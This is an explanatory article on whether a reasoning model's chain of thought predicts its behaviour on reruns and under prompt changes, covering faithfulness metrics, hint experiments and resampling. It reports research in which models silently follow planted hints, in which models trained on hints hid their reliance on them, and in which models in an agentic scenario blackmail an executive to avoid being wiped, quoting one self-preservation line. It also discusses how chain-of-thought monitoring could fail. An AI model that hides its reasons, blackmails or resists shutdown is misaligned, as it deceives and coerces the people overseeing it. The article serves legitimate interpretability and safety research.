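# Does a model's chain of thought predict what it will do on a rerun or when the prompt changes?

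## What it means to predict a model from its reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate working before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. The working is called chain of thought, and the text from a single run is called a reasoning trace. A trace reads much like a person thinking aloud, so people use it to predict whether the model would give the same answer if they ran it again, and whether the answer would change if they altered the prompt. One trace is often the only evidence they have.

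### Why one prompt yields many answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities. That token joins the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If z_i is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

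p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at T = 1. At T = 0.6 these become about 66 and 34 percent, and at T = 2 about 55 and 45 percent. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the sampler always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

A single sampled token can change the rest of a trace, which can run to thousands of tokens, because every later token depends on all the earlier ones. Two runs on the same prompt can diverge in their first sentence and end in different answers.

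Setting the temperature to zero would remove the randomness of sampling, but developers advise against it for reasoning models. The *Quickstart* guide for Qwen, a family of open-weight models, recommends a temperature of 0.6 for thinking mode and warns that greedy decoding (temperature zero) can cause endless repetition. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) examines this failure in detail. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) puts the usual recommendations between 0.6 and 1. With some hosted models, users can't control the temperature at all. DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), warns that the setting has no effect on its reasoning model.

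Even greedy decoding does not guarantee identical output from a hosted model. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to rounding. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the traces diverge from there.

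The target model is the one whose answers somebody wants to predict. Its behaviour is a distribution over traces and answers, and each run gives one sample from it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) argues that a single sample is inadequate for working out what caused an answer. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (Ivanova, Tyagi et al., 2026), which introduces a set of prediction tasks, gives a simple example in which a model is asked for a random number between 1 and 100 and answers 37. It would take many runs to tell whether the model leans towards low numbers.

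### Two forecasts about a kettle

A hypothetical shop uses a reasoning model to handle refund requests. The policy in the prompt allows refunds for faulty goods within thirty days and has no rule about lost receipts. A customer writes: "I bought this kettle three weeks ago. The lid cracked on Sunday. I have lost the receipt. I have shopped with you for years." Over a very large number of runs, the model answers "refund" 80 percent of the time and "refuse" 20 percent. The shop sees only one run, which ends in "refund".

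Rerun consistency is the probability that another run on the same prompt gives the same answer as the observed run. Here it is 0.8. If the shop had seen a run that ended in "refuse", it would have been 0.2, so rerun consistency depends on both the prompt and the observed answer. Two runs agree if their final answers match, even if their traces are worded very differently. A model that misreads the policy the same way every time has a rerun consistency of 1, so agreement doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

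Counterfactual sensitivity is how much a specified change to the prompt lowers the probability of the observed answer. Suppose the shop deletes one sentence of the customer's message at a time and runs the model many times on each shortened version:

| Sentence removed | Runs ending in "refund" | Fall from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The lid cracked on Sunday. | 10% | 70 points |
| I have shopped with you for years. | 50% | 30 points |
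| I have lost the receipt. | 95% | none |

The cracked lid matters most, as it should. The lost receipt scores zero because the measure counts only reductions in the observed answer's probability, and removing the receipt makes "refund" more likely. If the observed answer had been "refuse", the receipt would have counted, because removing it cuts the share of "refuse" from 20 percent to 5 percent. Each figure also describes only one particular edit. If the customer had mentioned the crack twice, deleting either mention alone might change nothing, even though the crack caused the answer.

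*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) defines both quantities this way. Its forecaster receives the prompt, the trace and the answer from one run, and must estimate each quantity without running the target model on the original prompt or any altered one.

A shop assistant deciding whether to accept the drafted refund would want to know the rerun consistency. If it is low, the customer's outcome depended partly on chance, and the case may deserve a human decision. Levy and colleagues mention similar decisions, such as whether to abstain, flag a query or send it to human review, which a deployed system has to make for each query and at scale. An auditor has more use for counterfactual sensitivity, because the sentence about years of custom moves the answer by 30 points even though the policy has no clause about loyal customers. Macar and colleagues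 study a case with higher stakes, in which a model decides whether to invite a job candidate to interview and the researchers change only the name on the résumé. They replace a name rather than delete a sentence, but the auditor would still be asking much the same question, which is whether a detail that should be irrelevant changes the decision.

In this literature, "consistency" can also mean whether a trace fits its own answer, as in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026). A trace that supports refusal but ends in "refund" is inconsistent in that sense, and anyone can check this from the one transcript. A trace that fits its answer may still have low rerun consistency, because the next run may reach the opposite answer through reasoning that fits equally well.

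### A true account, a cause and a predictor

People tend to run together three properties of a trace: its faithfulness, its causal role and its predictive value.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace, read as ordinary text, gives a true account of what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue against treating faithfulness as yes-or-no, because an explanation only approximates the process it describes, and a determined critic can always find an input where it doesn't match that process. They consider it more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task.

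Causal role concerns what would have happened if the text had been different, so researchers test it by intervening on the text. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, cuts a trace at set points, feeds the partial text back into a model and measures the resulting distribution over answers. Text can have a strong causal role without being a true account. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a trace may help a model reach the right answer even if it is not a valid derivation of that answer, let alone a faithful one.

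A chain of thought has predictive value if someone who has it can forecast the model's behaviour better than someone who has only the prompt and the answer.

A trace can be unfaithful and still have predictive value. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. The explanation is false, since none of the highlighted words or marks had any special influence on the output. But a user who notices the pattern can tell from the highlighting whether the output is correct.

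The explanation in that example also has no causal role. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where it does. The paper compares a model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can carry work forward only by adding a word to a whiteboard. The person may write in a private code. Similarly, a program might compute the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, but write each one down with 10 added: 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step it subtracts 10 from the numbers already written, calculates the next one and adds 10 to the result. A reader who takes the written numbers at face value is wrong about every one, but the program still computes with them, and a reader who has worked out the shift can predict the next entry.

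Sometimes the reader needs no code. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR asks whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, which requires less than containing everything relevant. In one of its toy examples, the model's prompt includes the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The trace contains a story about a dream in which the model was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, and later the question of what 16 plus 7 is. The dream is made up, so the trace fails what METR calls strict faithfulness. It passes a relaxed version because it includes every step from the clue to the answer, and an attentive reader could guess that the 23 did not come from solving the original problem.

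A trace's predictive value therefore depends on the reader's method. The claim that a trace carries no information is much stronger than the claim that it misleads someone who takes it at its word, because the stronger claim would have to hold for every method, including ones that ignore what the sentences mean. Suppose the kettle traces never mention the customer's loyalty, but tend to include the phrase "goodwill gesture" when loyalty affects the model's decision. Someone who had compared thousands of traces with the model's later behaviour might learn a good deal from that phrase, even though someone reading a single trace would learn nothing from it.

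A trace can also be faithful without being predictive. It could accurately describe one run, in which the answer depended on the cracked lid, and say little about the next, in which the answer might depend on the receipt. This makes both predictive success and failure hard to interpret as evidence about faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common working rule under which an explanation counts as unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own. The rule suits a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input better than it suits a sampled trace. Successful prediction also proves little about faithfulness, as the example of the punctuation marks shows.

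### Ways to get a forecast

The easiest approach to set up is to read the trace. An untrained reader, either a person or another language model, takes the sentences in their ordinary meaning and judges how settled the answer looks or which facts it depends on. Levy and colleagues call this naive reading, and they apply the term even to very capable language models because they lack practice with the target model's habits.

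An assessor is a second model trained to predict a target model's behaviour from its reasoning traces. Its makers collect many traces from the target and run it repeatedly to measure how it behaves. The Behavior Forecaster that Levy and colleagues built is a large network of this sort. Ivanova and colleagues include a much simpler classifier that uses only word frequencies, giving extra weight to words that are rare across the collection (TF-IDF). *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) examines how the visible reasoning is organised, and its interpretation does not depend on the text being faithful. Any method trained on examples can come to rely on accidental features of those examples. For instance, long traces are likelier to be near their end, so a classifier meant to predict whether a model is about to stop reasoning can score well by measuring length. This is why it is important to run out-of-distribution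 tests, which use data of a different kind from the data the method learned from.

Resampling measures the answer directly instead of inferring it. Researchers run the target model many times, from the start or from some point inside a trace, and treat the results as the true values when judging the other methods. The drawback is that every run requires generating a new trace.

The remaining option is to use the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from them. It needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model rarely have. *State over Tokens* points out that only the tokens persist from one step to the next, and that the network could rebuild its internal state from them exactly. So if a probe predicts better than a reader of the text, it is using a more convenient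 form of information that the text and the model's weights already determine.

### How to read the scores

Rerun consistency and counterfactual sensitivity are numbers between 0 and 1. Levy and colleagues score forecasts of them mainly by Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. Suppose four prompts have true consistencies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and a forecaster gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Every forecast is too low, but the order is right, so the correlation is 1. Swapping the top two forecasts would lower it to 0.8, and reversing the whole order would give −1. Forecasts unrelated to the truth score around 0. A correct ranking is enough for choosing the hundred least consistent answers to send to a human, but a rule such as "review anything below 0.7" needs accurate values too. Under that rule, this forecaster would send every case to review. Some results also include Pearson correlation,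 which reflects the spacing between the numbers but doesn't change when all the forecasts are too low by the same amount.

Other tasks have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the model will stop reasoning soon. For these, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. If two "yes" cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two "no" cases score 0.6 and 0.1, the "yes" case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

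Turning a monitor's score into a yes-or-no decision requires a cutoff. Ivanova and colleagues grade the resulting decisions by g-mean squared, which is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. A monitor that catches 8 of 10 "yes" cases and correctly clears 5 of 10 "no" cases gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while flipping a fair coin gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Answering "yes" every time gives 1 × 0 = 0. The measure is preferred to the more familiar F1 score for this reason, since F1 ignores true negatives and would give about 0.67 for always answering "yes" on an evenly split test. A monitor that ranks cases fairly well can still have a g-mean squared below 0.25 if it leans strongly towards one answer, or if its cutoff suited the tuning data but not the new data. AUC does not depend on a cutoff, so a respectable AUC with a poor g-mean squared suggests that the monitor's scores contain some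 signal but the cutoff is in the wrong place.

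## Hints that change the answer without being mentioned

The best-known evidence that traces can mislead comes from experiments with hints, which are cues in the prompt that favour one answer. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question without a hint, then again with one added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches from another answer to C, they count the hint as having influenced it and check whether the second trace mentions the professor. The acknowledgement rate is the share of these switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. Most papers call it a faithfulness rate.

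This is a rough test of whether adding a hint changes the model's answer. It usually compares one run with the hint to one without, though a proper measurement would use many of each. The test is relevant to prediction because the researchers already know how the model answered without the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before reasoning models were common. They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models' explanations rarely mentioned these features, even when the features changed the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Anthropic's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time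 and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The same team also trained models by rewarding them for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose the hinted answer over 99 percent of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in their traces less than 2 percent of the time. Anthropic illustrates this with a medical question about what increases cancer risk. In its trace, the model argues at length for fish, the hinted wrong answer, and never refers to the hint.

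### Twelve open-weight models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. All the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong option, chosen at random.

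Five of the hints were lines of text, and together they flipped 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. Overall, it found that 69.7 percent of the traces acknowledged the hint, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 percent.

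| Hint | What the added line claims | Flipped answers | Acknowledged (Sonnet judge) | Acknowledged (pattern matching plus judges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | An answer-key tag lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
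| Grader | The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The Sonnet judge found the least acknowledgement for the two hints that apply social pressure, although Young had expected the metadata and grader hints to score lowest. Young tentatively suggests that training encourages models to flag ethical violations, which would make them more likely to mention a stolen answer key in the trace than deference to a professor.

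Some of the flips probably had nothing to do with the hints. Young set the temperature to zero, but the models ran on hosted services, where that doesn't guarantee identical output. The sixth hint, which only reordered the options so that the target came first, produced 186 flips in 5,976 runs. If a similar number of the consistency hint's flips happened by chance, the models had no hint influence to acknowledge in those runs, and removing them would raise that hint's acknowledgment rate from 35.5 to about 50 percent. The same correction would raise the unethical hint's rate only from 79 to 84 percent. Reordering the options may itself have changed some answers, so 186 is not a clean estimate of chance flips, but it suggests that the consistency hint's rate, the lowest in the table, is also the least reliable.

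### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The last two columns of the table describe the same traces but differ by 43 points for the professor hint. Young (2026) examines why in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. The simplest of three classifiers searches each trace for 38 text patterns, such as a reference to what the professor suggested, and finds acknowledgement in 74.4 percent of the 10,276 cases. The second also sends traces with no match to a panel of three language models, which raises the rate to 82.6 percent. The third, the Sonnet judge, gives the 69.7 percent already reported.

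For the professor hint, 883 traces count as acknowledging it under the second method but not under the Sonnet judge, and only 2 the other way round. Nearly all the traces refer to the professor. The disagreement is over whether the reference did any work in the reasoning. The two methods agree on 56.5 percent of these traces, but one of them says yes 97.3 percent of the time and the other 53.9 percent, so they would agree on about 53.7 percent even if their verdicts were unrelated. Cohen's kappa expresses agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

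κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement. For the grader hint it is 0.42.

The models' rankings differ between the two methods, although *Lie to Me* describes them as stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pattern-based method and seventh under the Sonnet judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. DeepSeek R1 scores 94.8 percent under one method and 74.8 percent under the other, compared with the 39 percent that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit than theirs, and the hosted version of R1 may have changed between the two studies, so the gap between 39 and 74.8 percent can't be attributed to the classifier alone.

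The looser standard may be more useful for forecasting. Suppose a trace mentions that a professor favours C, works through the problem and arrives at C. A strict judge could decide that the reasoning didn't depend on the professor's view. In these data, though, the answer changed when that view was left out of the prompt, and the passing mention would have been a reason to expect that change.

The acknowledgement rate alone doesn't show how well a mention of the hint predicts a changed answer. These percentages cover only cases where the answer changed, so they correspond to a true positive rate. They don't show how often traces mention hints that had no effect. If traces mentioned the professor 97 percent of the time whether or not the answer changed, the mention would have no predictive value.

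### The trace and the final response

People who use a hosted model often see only its final response. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and the responses separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted wrong answer:

| Where the keywords appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and response | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
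| Response only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

How often a keyword appears in the trace but not in the response varies widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used a keyword in 93 percent of its 819 traces and in none of its responses. For Qwen3.5-27B, the trace-only share was 19.6 percent. Someone who reads only the response will therefore miss most of the references to hints, even though traces have limits too.

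The exact percentages should be read with caution because keyword matching can err in both directions. Young calls it conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it can also count words that don't refer to the hint. The keywords include "consistent" for the consistency hint and "source" for the metadata hint. Either could easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning about chemistry or law, and the traces are much longer than the responses. So the 11.8 percent with no keyword anywhere probably understates how often a trace fails to acknowledge the hint.

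### Which sentence led to which

Readers can be misled by an omitted hint, but they can also misread the sentences that do appear in a trace. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell how those sentences depend on one another.

The researchers took traces by DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 grade-school maths problems. To find the true links between sentences, they deleted one sentence from a trace, left everything else in place and had the model write a later sentence again with greedy decoding. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new versions from 0 to 10. The researchers counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one if the score was 2 or less and as independent if it was 8 or more, and discarded the scores in between.

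Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed the trace up to the target and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which changed the target when deleted. Participants had to find that sentence, and they could see how the target would begin without it. They averaged 29.0 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and the best participant scored 48 percent. Neither familiarity with reasoning traces nor spending longer on a question made a detectable difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same option, that option was right 40 percent of the time.

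Readers were 37.8 percent accurate on DeepSeek R1's traces, which is better than guessing, and 20.9 percent accurate on Qwen's, which is slightly worse.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because deleting it changes how the model opens its next sentence. An earlier sentence that restates the figures is a natural choice, but if it is deleted, the model can still find them in the prompt. A reader who picked the restatement may have been right about where the number mattered and wrong only about the effect of deleting that sentence.

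The study also did not test whether participants could predict a change in the final answer. The models solved every problem correctly, and participants predicted changes in the next sentence. Their low scores are good evidence that the links people see in a trace are often not the ones that determine its wording.

### The trace as working memory

*State over Tokens*, the paper with the whiteboard and the shifted Catalan numbers, offers an explanation for results like these. Levy and colleagues separate the reasoning tokens, which the model uses, from the reasoning text, which is what those tokens mean to someone reading them as English. They describe generation as a loop. If S₀ is the prompt, S_k is the prompt plus the first k tokens, and M is the model, then

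S_(k+1) = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Since only the tokens persist from one step to the next, they are the state of the computation, in the sense in which a saved file holds the state of a game. The file has to contain what is needed to carry on. It doesn't have to record how the player got there.

Levy and colleagues identify two mistakes people make about this state. The first is to assume that it records everything the model computes. A program could calculate two Catalan numbers in each step and write down only the second, and the written sequence would not show that it had calculated the others. The second mistake is to assume that the words have the same meaning in the model's computation as they do for a reader. A sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might work inside the model as a marker for something unrelated to reconsidering.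 Levy and colleagues argue that this is possible but do not demonstrate it in a real trace.

The loop may also explain why hints go unmentioned. S₀ includes the hint, and every later state includes S₀, so the professor's opinion is available to the network at every step and copying it into the trace would store nothing new. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a research note from the MATS training programme, similarly suggests that sentences in a trace generally serve some function, so the model may not mention a fact when doing so brings no benefit.

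The model and the tokens so far determine the probabilities of everything that comes next in this run. But a prompt without the hint starts from a different starting state, S₀, and is likely to produce a different trace. A reader who could decode the state perfectly would know how this computation continues, but to predict what happens without the hint, they would still need to know how the model behaves from that other starting state.

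### Hints that take some working out

If traces leave out what the model doesn't need to write down, then a hint that takes several steps to use should show up in them. METR tested this in August 2025 with clues to questions that the models could not otherwise answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model was using it (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The model did not have to admit this openly, since even a false story like the invented dream can reveal that it used a clue.

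In METR's setting, the questions were infeasible without the clue, so detecting that a model used the clue is nearly the same as predicting that its answer would change if the clue were removed. This doesn't hold for ordinary questions, where a model may use a hint even though it could have reached the same answer without it.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) provides separate evidence from 11 models in six families. Its simple hints stated the wrong answer outright. Its complex hints encoded the wrong answer, for example as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C. The study used only questions that the model could already answer correctly in at least two of four runs. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this filter roughly halved how often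 the model appeared to follow complex hints, which supports the suspicion that some apparent hint-following is just a wrong guess that happens to match the hint.

With simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer and left the hint unmentioned more often than it gave that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI shows users a summary of its GPT models' reasoning, so the summary may have dropped some mentions that were in the full reasoning. With complex hints, the largest difference was 5 points. When models followed a complex hint, they wrote out how they decoded it.

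This result is partly due to how seldom the models followed complex hints. They may have been unable to decode some hints, or may not have needed them for questions they could already solve. Dhoot and Hao point out that the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Dhoot and Hao also measured how much each model needed its chain of thought to decode a hint, by comparing its accuracy with written reasoning to its accuracy when forced to answer at once. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find (381 × 350) mod 4 without written reasoning, but most of the other models could not. Models mostly still mentioned the hints they could decode this way, so necessity alone doesn't explain why they mention hints. No combination of model and task had a concealment rate above 30 percent. Dhoot and Hao find this encouraging, but they caution that the habit of writing out unnecessary steps could disappear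 if developers trained models against a monitor.

### Is an omission only an incomplete account?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that omitting the hint doesn't by itself make a trace unfaithful. A few paragraphs of English can't capture every detail of a computation spread across a whole network, so a trace that leaves out the hint may be incomplete but still accurate in what it includes.

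They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, using a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares that marked the favoured option as hints. At least 80 percent of the flipped answers came with traces that did not mention the hint. When they replaced each of those same traces with an ellipsis, the answer changed for more than 20 percent of the traces in many settings, and for 60 percent in one. In another test, they altered the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that mattered to the answer. Pasting a hinted trace into the unhinted prompt also shifted the model towards the hinted answer, even if the trace never mentioned the hint. So these traces often affect the answer, and it would be wrong to dismiss them all as explanations made up afterwards.

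Their other argument relies on repeated sampling. If a trace omits the hint only because it is a selective summary, another run might include it. Out of n runs that switch to the hinted answer, suppose c mention the hint. The chance that a random set of k runs contains at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With the professor hint, this reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for Gemma-3-4b, though it stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With the other two hints it barely rose for any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise fits incomplete reporting and does not fit faithfulness that occurs at random.

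The formula gives Zaman and Srivastava less support than that, because faithful@k rises with more attempts whatever the reason some runs mention the hint. If 10 of 100 runs mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is about 0.84. A flat curve means only that hardly any run mentions the hint. The language model used to detect mentions was also inaccurate: only 36 percent of the traces it flagged contained one, and it caught only 31 percent of the traces that did. With 16 attempts, a single false alarm counts as a success. Zaman and Srivastava reran the ellipsis and unlearning tests on traces with no hint words at all and reached the same conclusions, so that part of their case is better supported.

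Even if they are right about faithfulness, that may not help a forecaster, as the cancer question shows. Suppose the trace compares the options, gives real reasons for concern about fish and settles on fish, and those reasons did contribute to the answer. A simulator is a person or model that predicts the target model's answer to a changed question from its original answer and explanation. Here, it must predict the answer without the hint. None of the stated reasons depends on the hint, so the obvious forecast is still fish. That forecast is wrong in every case the experiment selects, because it selects only cases where the model answers differently without the hint. A reader who assumed that an unacknowledged hint made no difference would be wrong about 3,115 of the 10,276 flipped answers in *Lie to Me*, by the Sonnet judge's count.

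Zaman and Srivastava write that, in practice, an explanation has enough detail when an observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction, and they accept that such an explanation might still omit the hint. Reproducing the model's answer to the prompt it saw is easier than predicting its answer with one line removed, and a trace that is good enough for the first task can still mislead an observer about the second. For a reader who has only one trace, the relevant figure is faithful@1, even when faithful@16 is high.

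A reader who also has the prompt could do better by ignoring the trace and predicting that the answer depends on the hint whenever the two match. Young's models got about 20 percent of the questions wrong without hints. If those errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the models would have given the hinted answer anyway about 7 percent of the time, while the text hints flipped about 34 percent of answers. The rule would then be right in roughly five out of six cases where the answer matches the hint. An acknowledgement rate does not show whether reading the trace improves on that. The rule works so well because the experimenter planted one conspicuous hint and always pointed it at a wrong answer. In the kettle message, nothing marks the sentence about years of custom as suspect, and an untrained reader would have no reason to test it if the trace left it out.

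## Measuring behaviour by resampling, and what it costs

Resampling can show which parts of a prompt matter, even when nobody has planted a hint in it. It can also measure how much one sentence of the reasoning changes the outcome. The resulting counts are only estimates, and precise ones take many runs. This also applies to the hard tasks of Ivanova and colleagues, which use such counts as the correct values.

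### Resampling from one sentence onwards

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to measure the effect of a single sentence in a trace. The model continues 100 times from the text just before the sentence, then 100 times with the sentence left in place. If the two sets of final answers differ, the sentence affected the outcome.

Some of the continuations without S_i begin with a new sentence that means much the same thing, and these reveal little about what happens when the idea is missing. To filter them out, the researchers use a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They keep a continuation only if its new sentence, T_i, is less similar to S_i than the median pair of sentences in their data. The importance of the sentence is then

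importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ]

where A is the answer with S_i in place, A′ is the answer without it, and ≉ means "not similar to". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q it is the sum of P(a) × ln(P(a)/Q(a)) over all answers a. Suppose the kettle model refunds 80 percent of the time with a certain sentence in its trace and 50 percent of the time without it. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. Identical distributions give 0. The measure is never negative, so it doesn't show which answer gained.

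Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, covering ten maths problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and went back over earlier steps, had the most influence on the answer, and calculations had less. The order was reversed in a test that takes less compute, in which the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. A plan has little effect on an immediate answer because the model hasn't yet carried it out, and by the time a calculation appears, the plan may already have made it inevitable.

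The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations per sentence means generating about 14,400 continuations for one trace. If the average continuation is half as long as the trace, they total roughly 30 million tokens, or about 7,000 times the original trace's length.

### Ideas that return after removal

Removing a sentence leaves in place the prompt and earlier reasoning that led the model to write it, so the model often expresses the same idea a few sentences later. The answer then hardly changes, and the sentence looks unimportant even if the idea is essential.

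Macar and colleagues measure how persistently an idea returns. They resample from the target sentence and search the new text for its closest match. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that point, and they continue until the idea no longer appears. The number of rounds it survives is its resilience. They also define a stricter version of importance, which uses only continuations where nothing similar to S_i occurs at any later point:

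importance++(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

The researchers tested both measures on a blackmail scenario adapted from earlier Anthropic research. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a fictional company's email. The emails reveal that Kyle, the new chief technology officer, is going to wipe Alex at 5 pm, and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations from every sentence. Another language model classified the responses.

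Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, lasting only about one to four rounds. Eliminating them from the rest of the trace gave a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If the probability of blackmail were around 50%, that would be a change of 2 to 4 percentage points. Planning sentences had a larger effect, although the simpler measure had shown little difference between sentence types.

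Planning scores high partly because of the stricter measure. A model that never writes anything resembling a plan to threaten Kyle will seldom threaten him, so most continuations without the plan also lack blackmail. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because a model could easily blackmail Kyle without writing about its survival.

Even so, the result covers only sentences in the trace. With the sentence about survival removed, the prompt still contains the emails announcing the wipe and the instructions telling the model to consider what its situation means for its goals. Macar and colleagues present the result as a null finding and don't claim that self-preservation plays no part. A reader who took the sentence as the model's reason might predict that the model wouldn't blackmail Kyle if no one planned to wipe it. That prediction could be correct even though the sentence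 had almost no effect. Testing it would mean changing the emails and rerunning the model from the start.

How researchers edit a trace also affects what they find. Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Handwritten sentences, and sentences copied from other traces, changed the blackmail rate very little. The researchers then resampled, having the model write many candidate sentences at the same point and keeping those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model ignored about 25 percent of the handwritten insertions, compared with 11 percent of the resampled ones. A model may ignore or correct text that it would not have written there, so a handwritten edit that changes nothing is weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter.

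### Carrying a hint's effect without mentioning it

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study traces that leave out a hint. They gave the same 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, adding a line that said a professor favoured one of the wrong answers. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint.

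Like Zaman and Srivastava, they then transplanted the trace into the unhinted prompt. They ran the model 100 times from the trace's first sentence, then did the same from its first two sentences, its first three, and so on to the end. The share of runs that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence.

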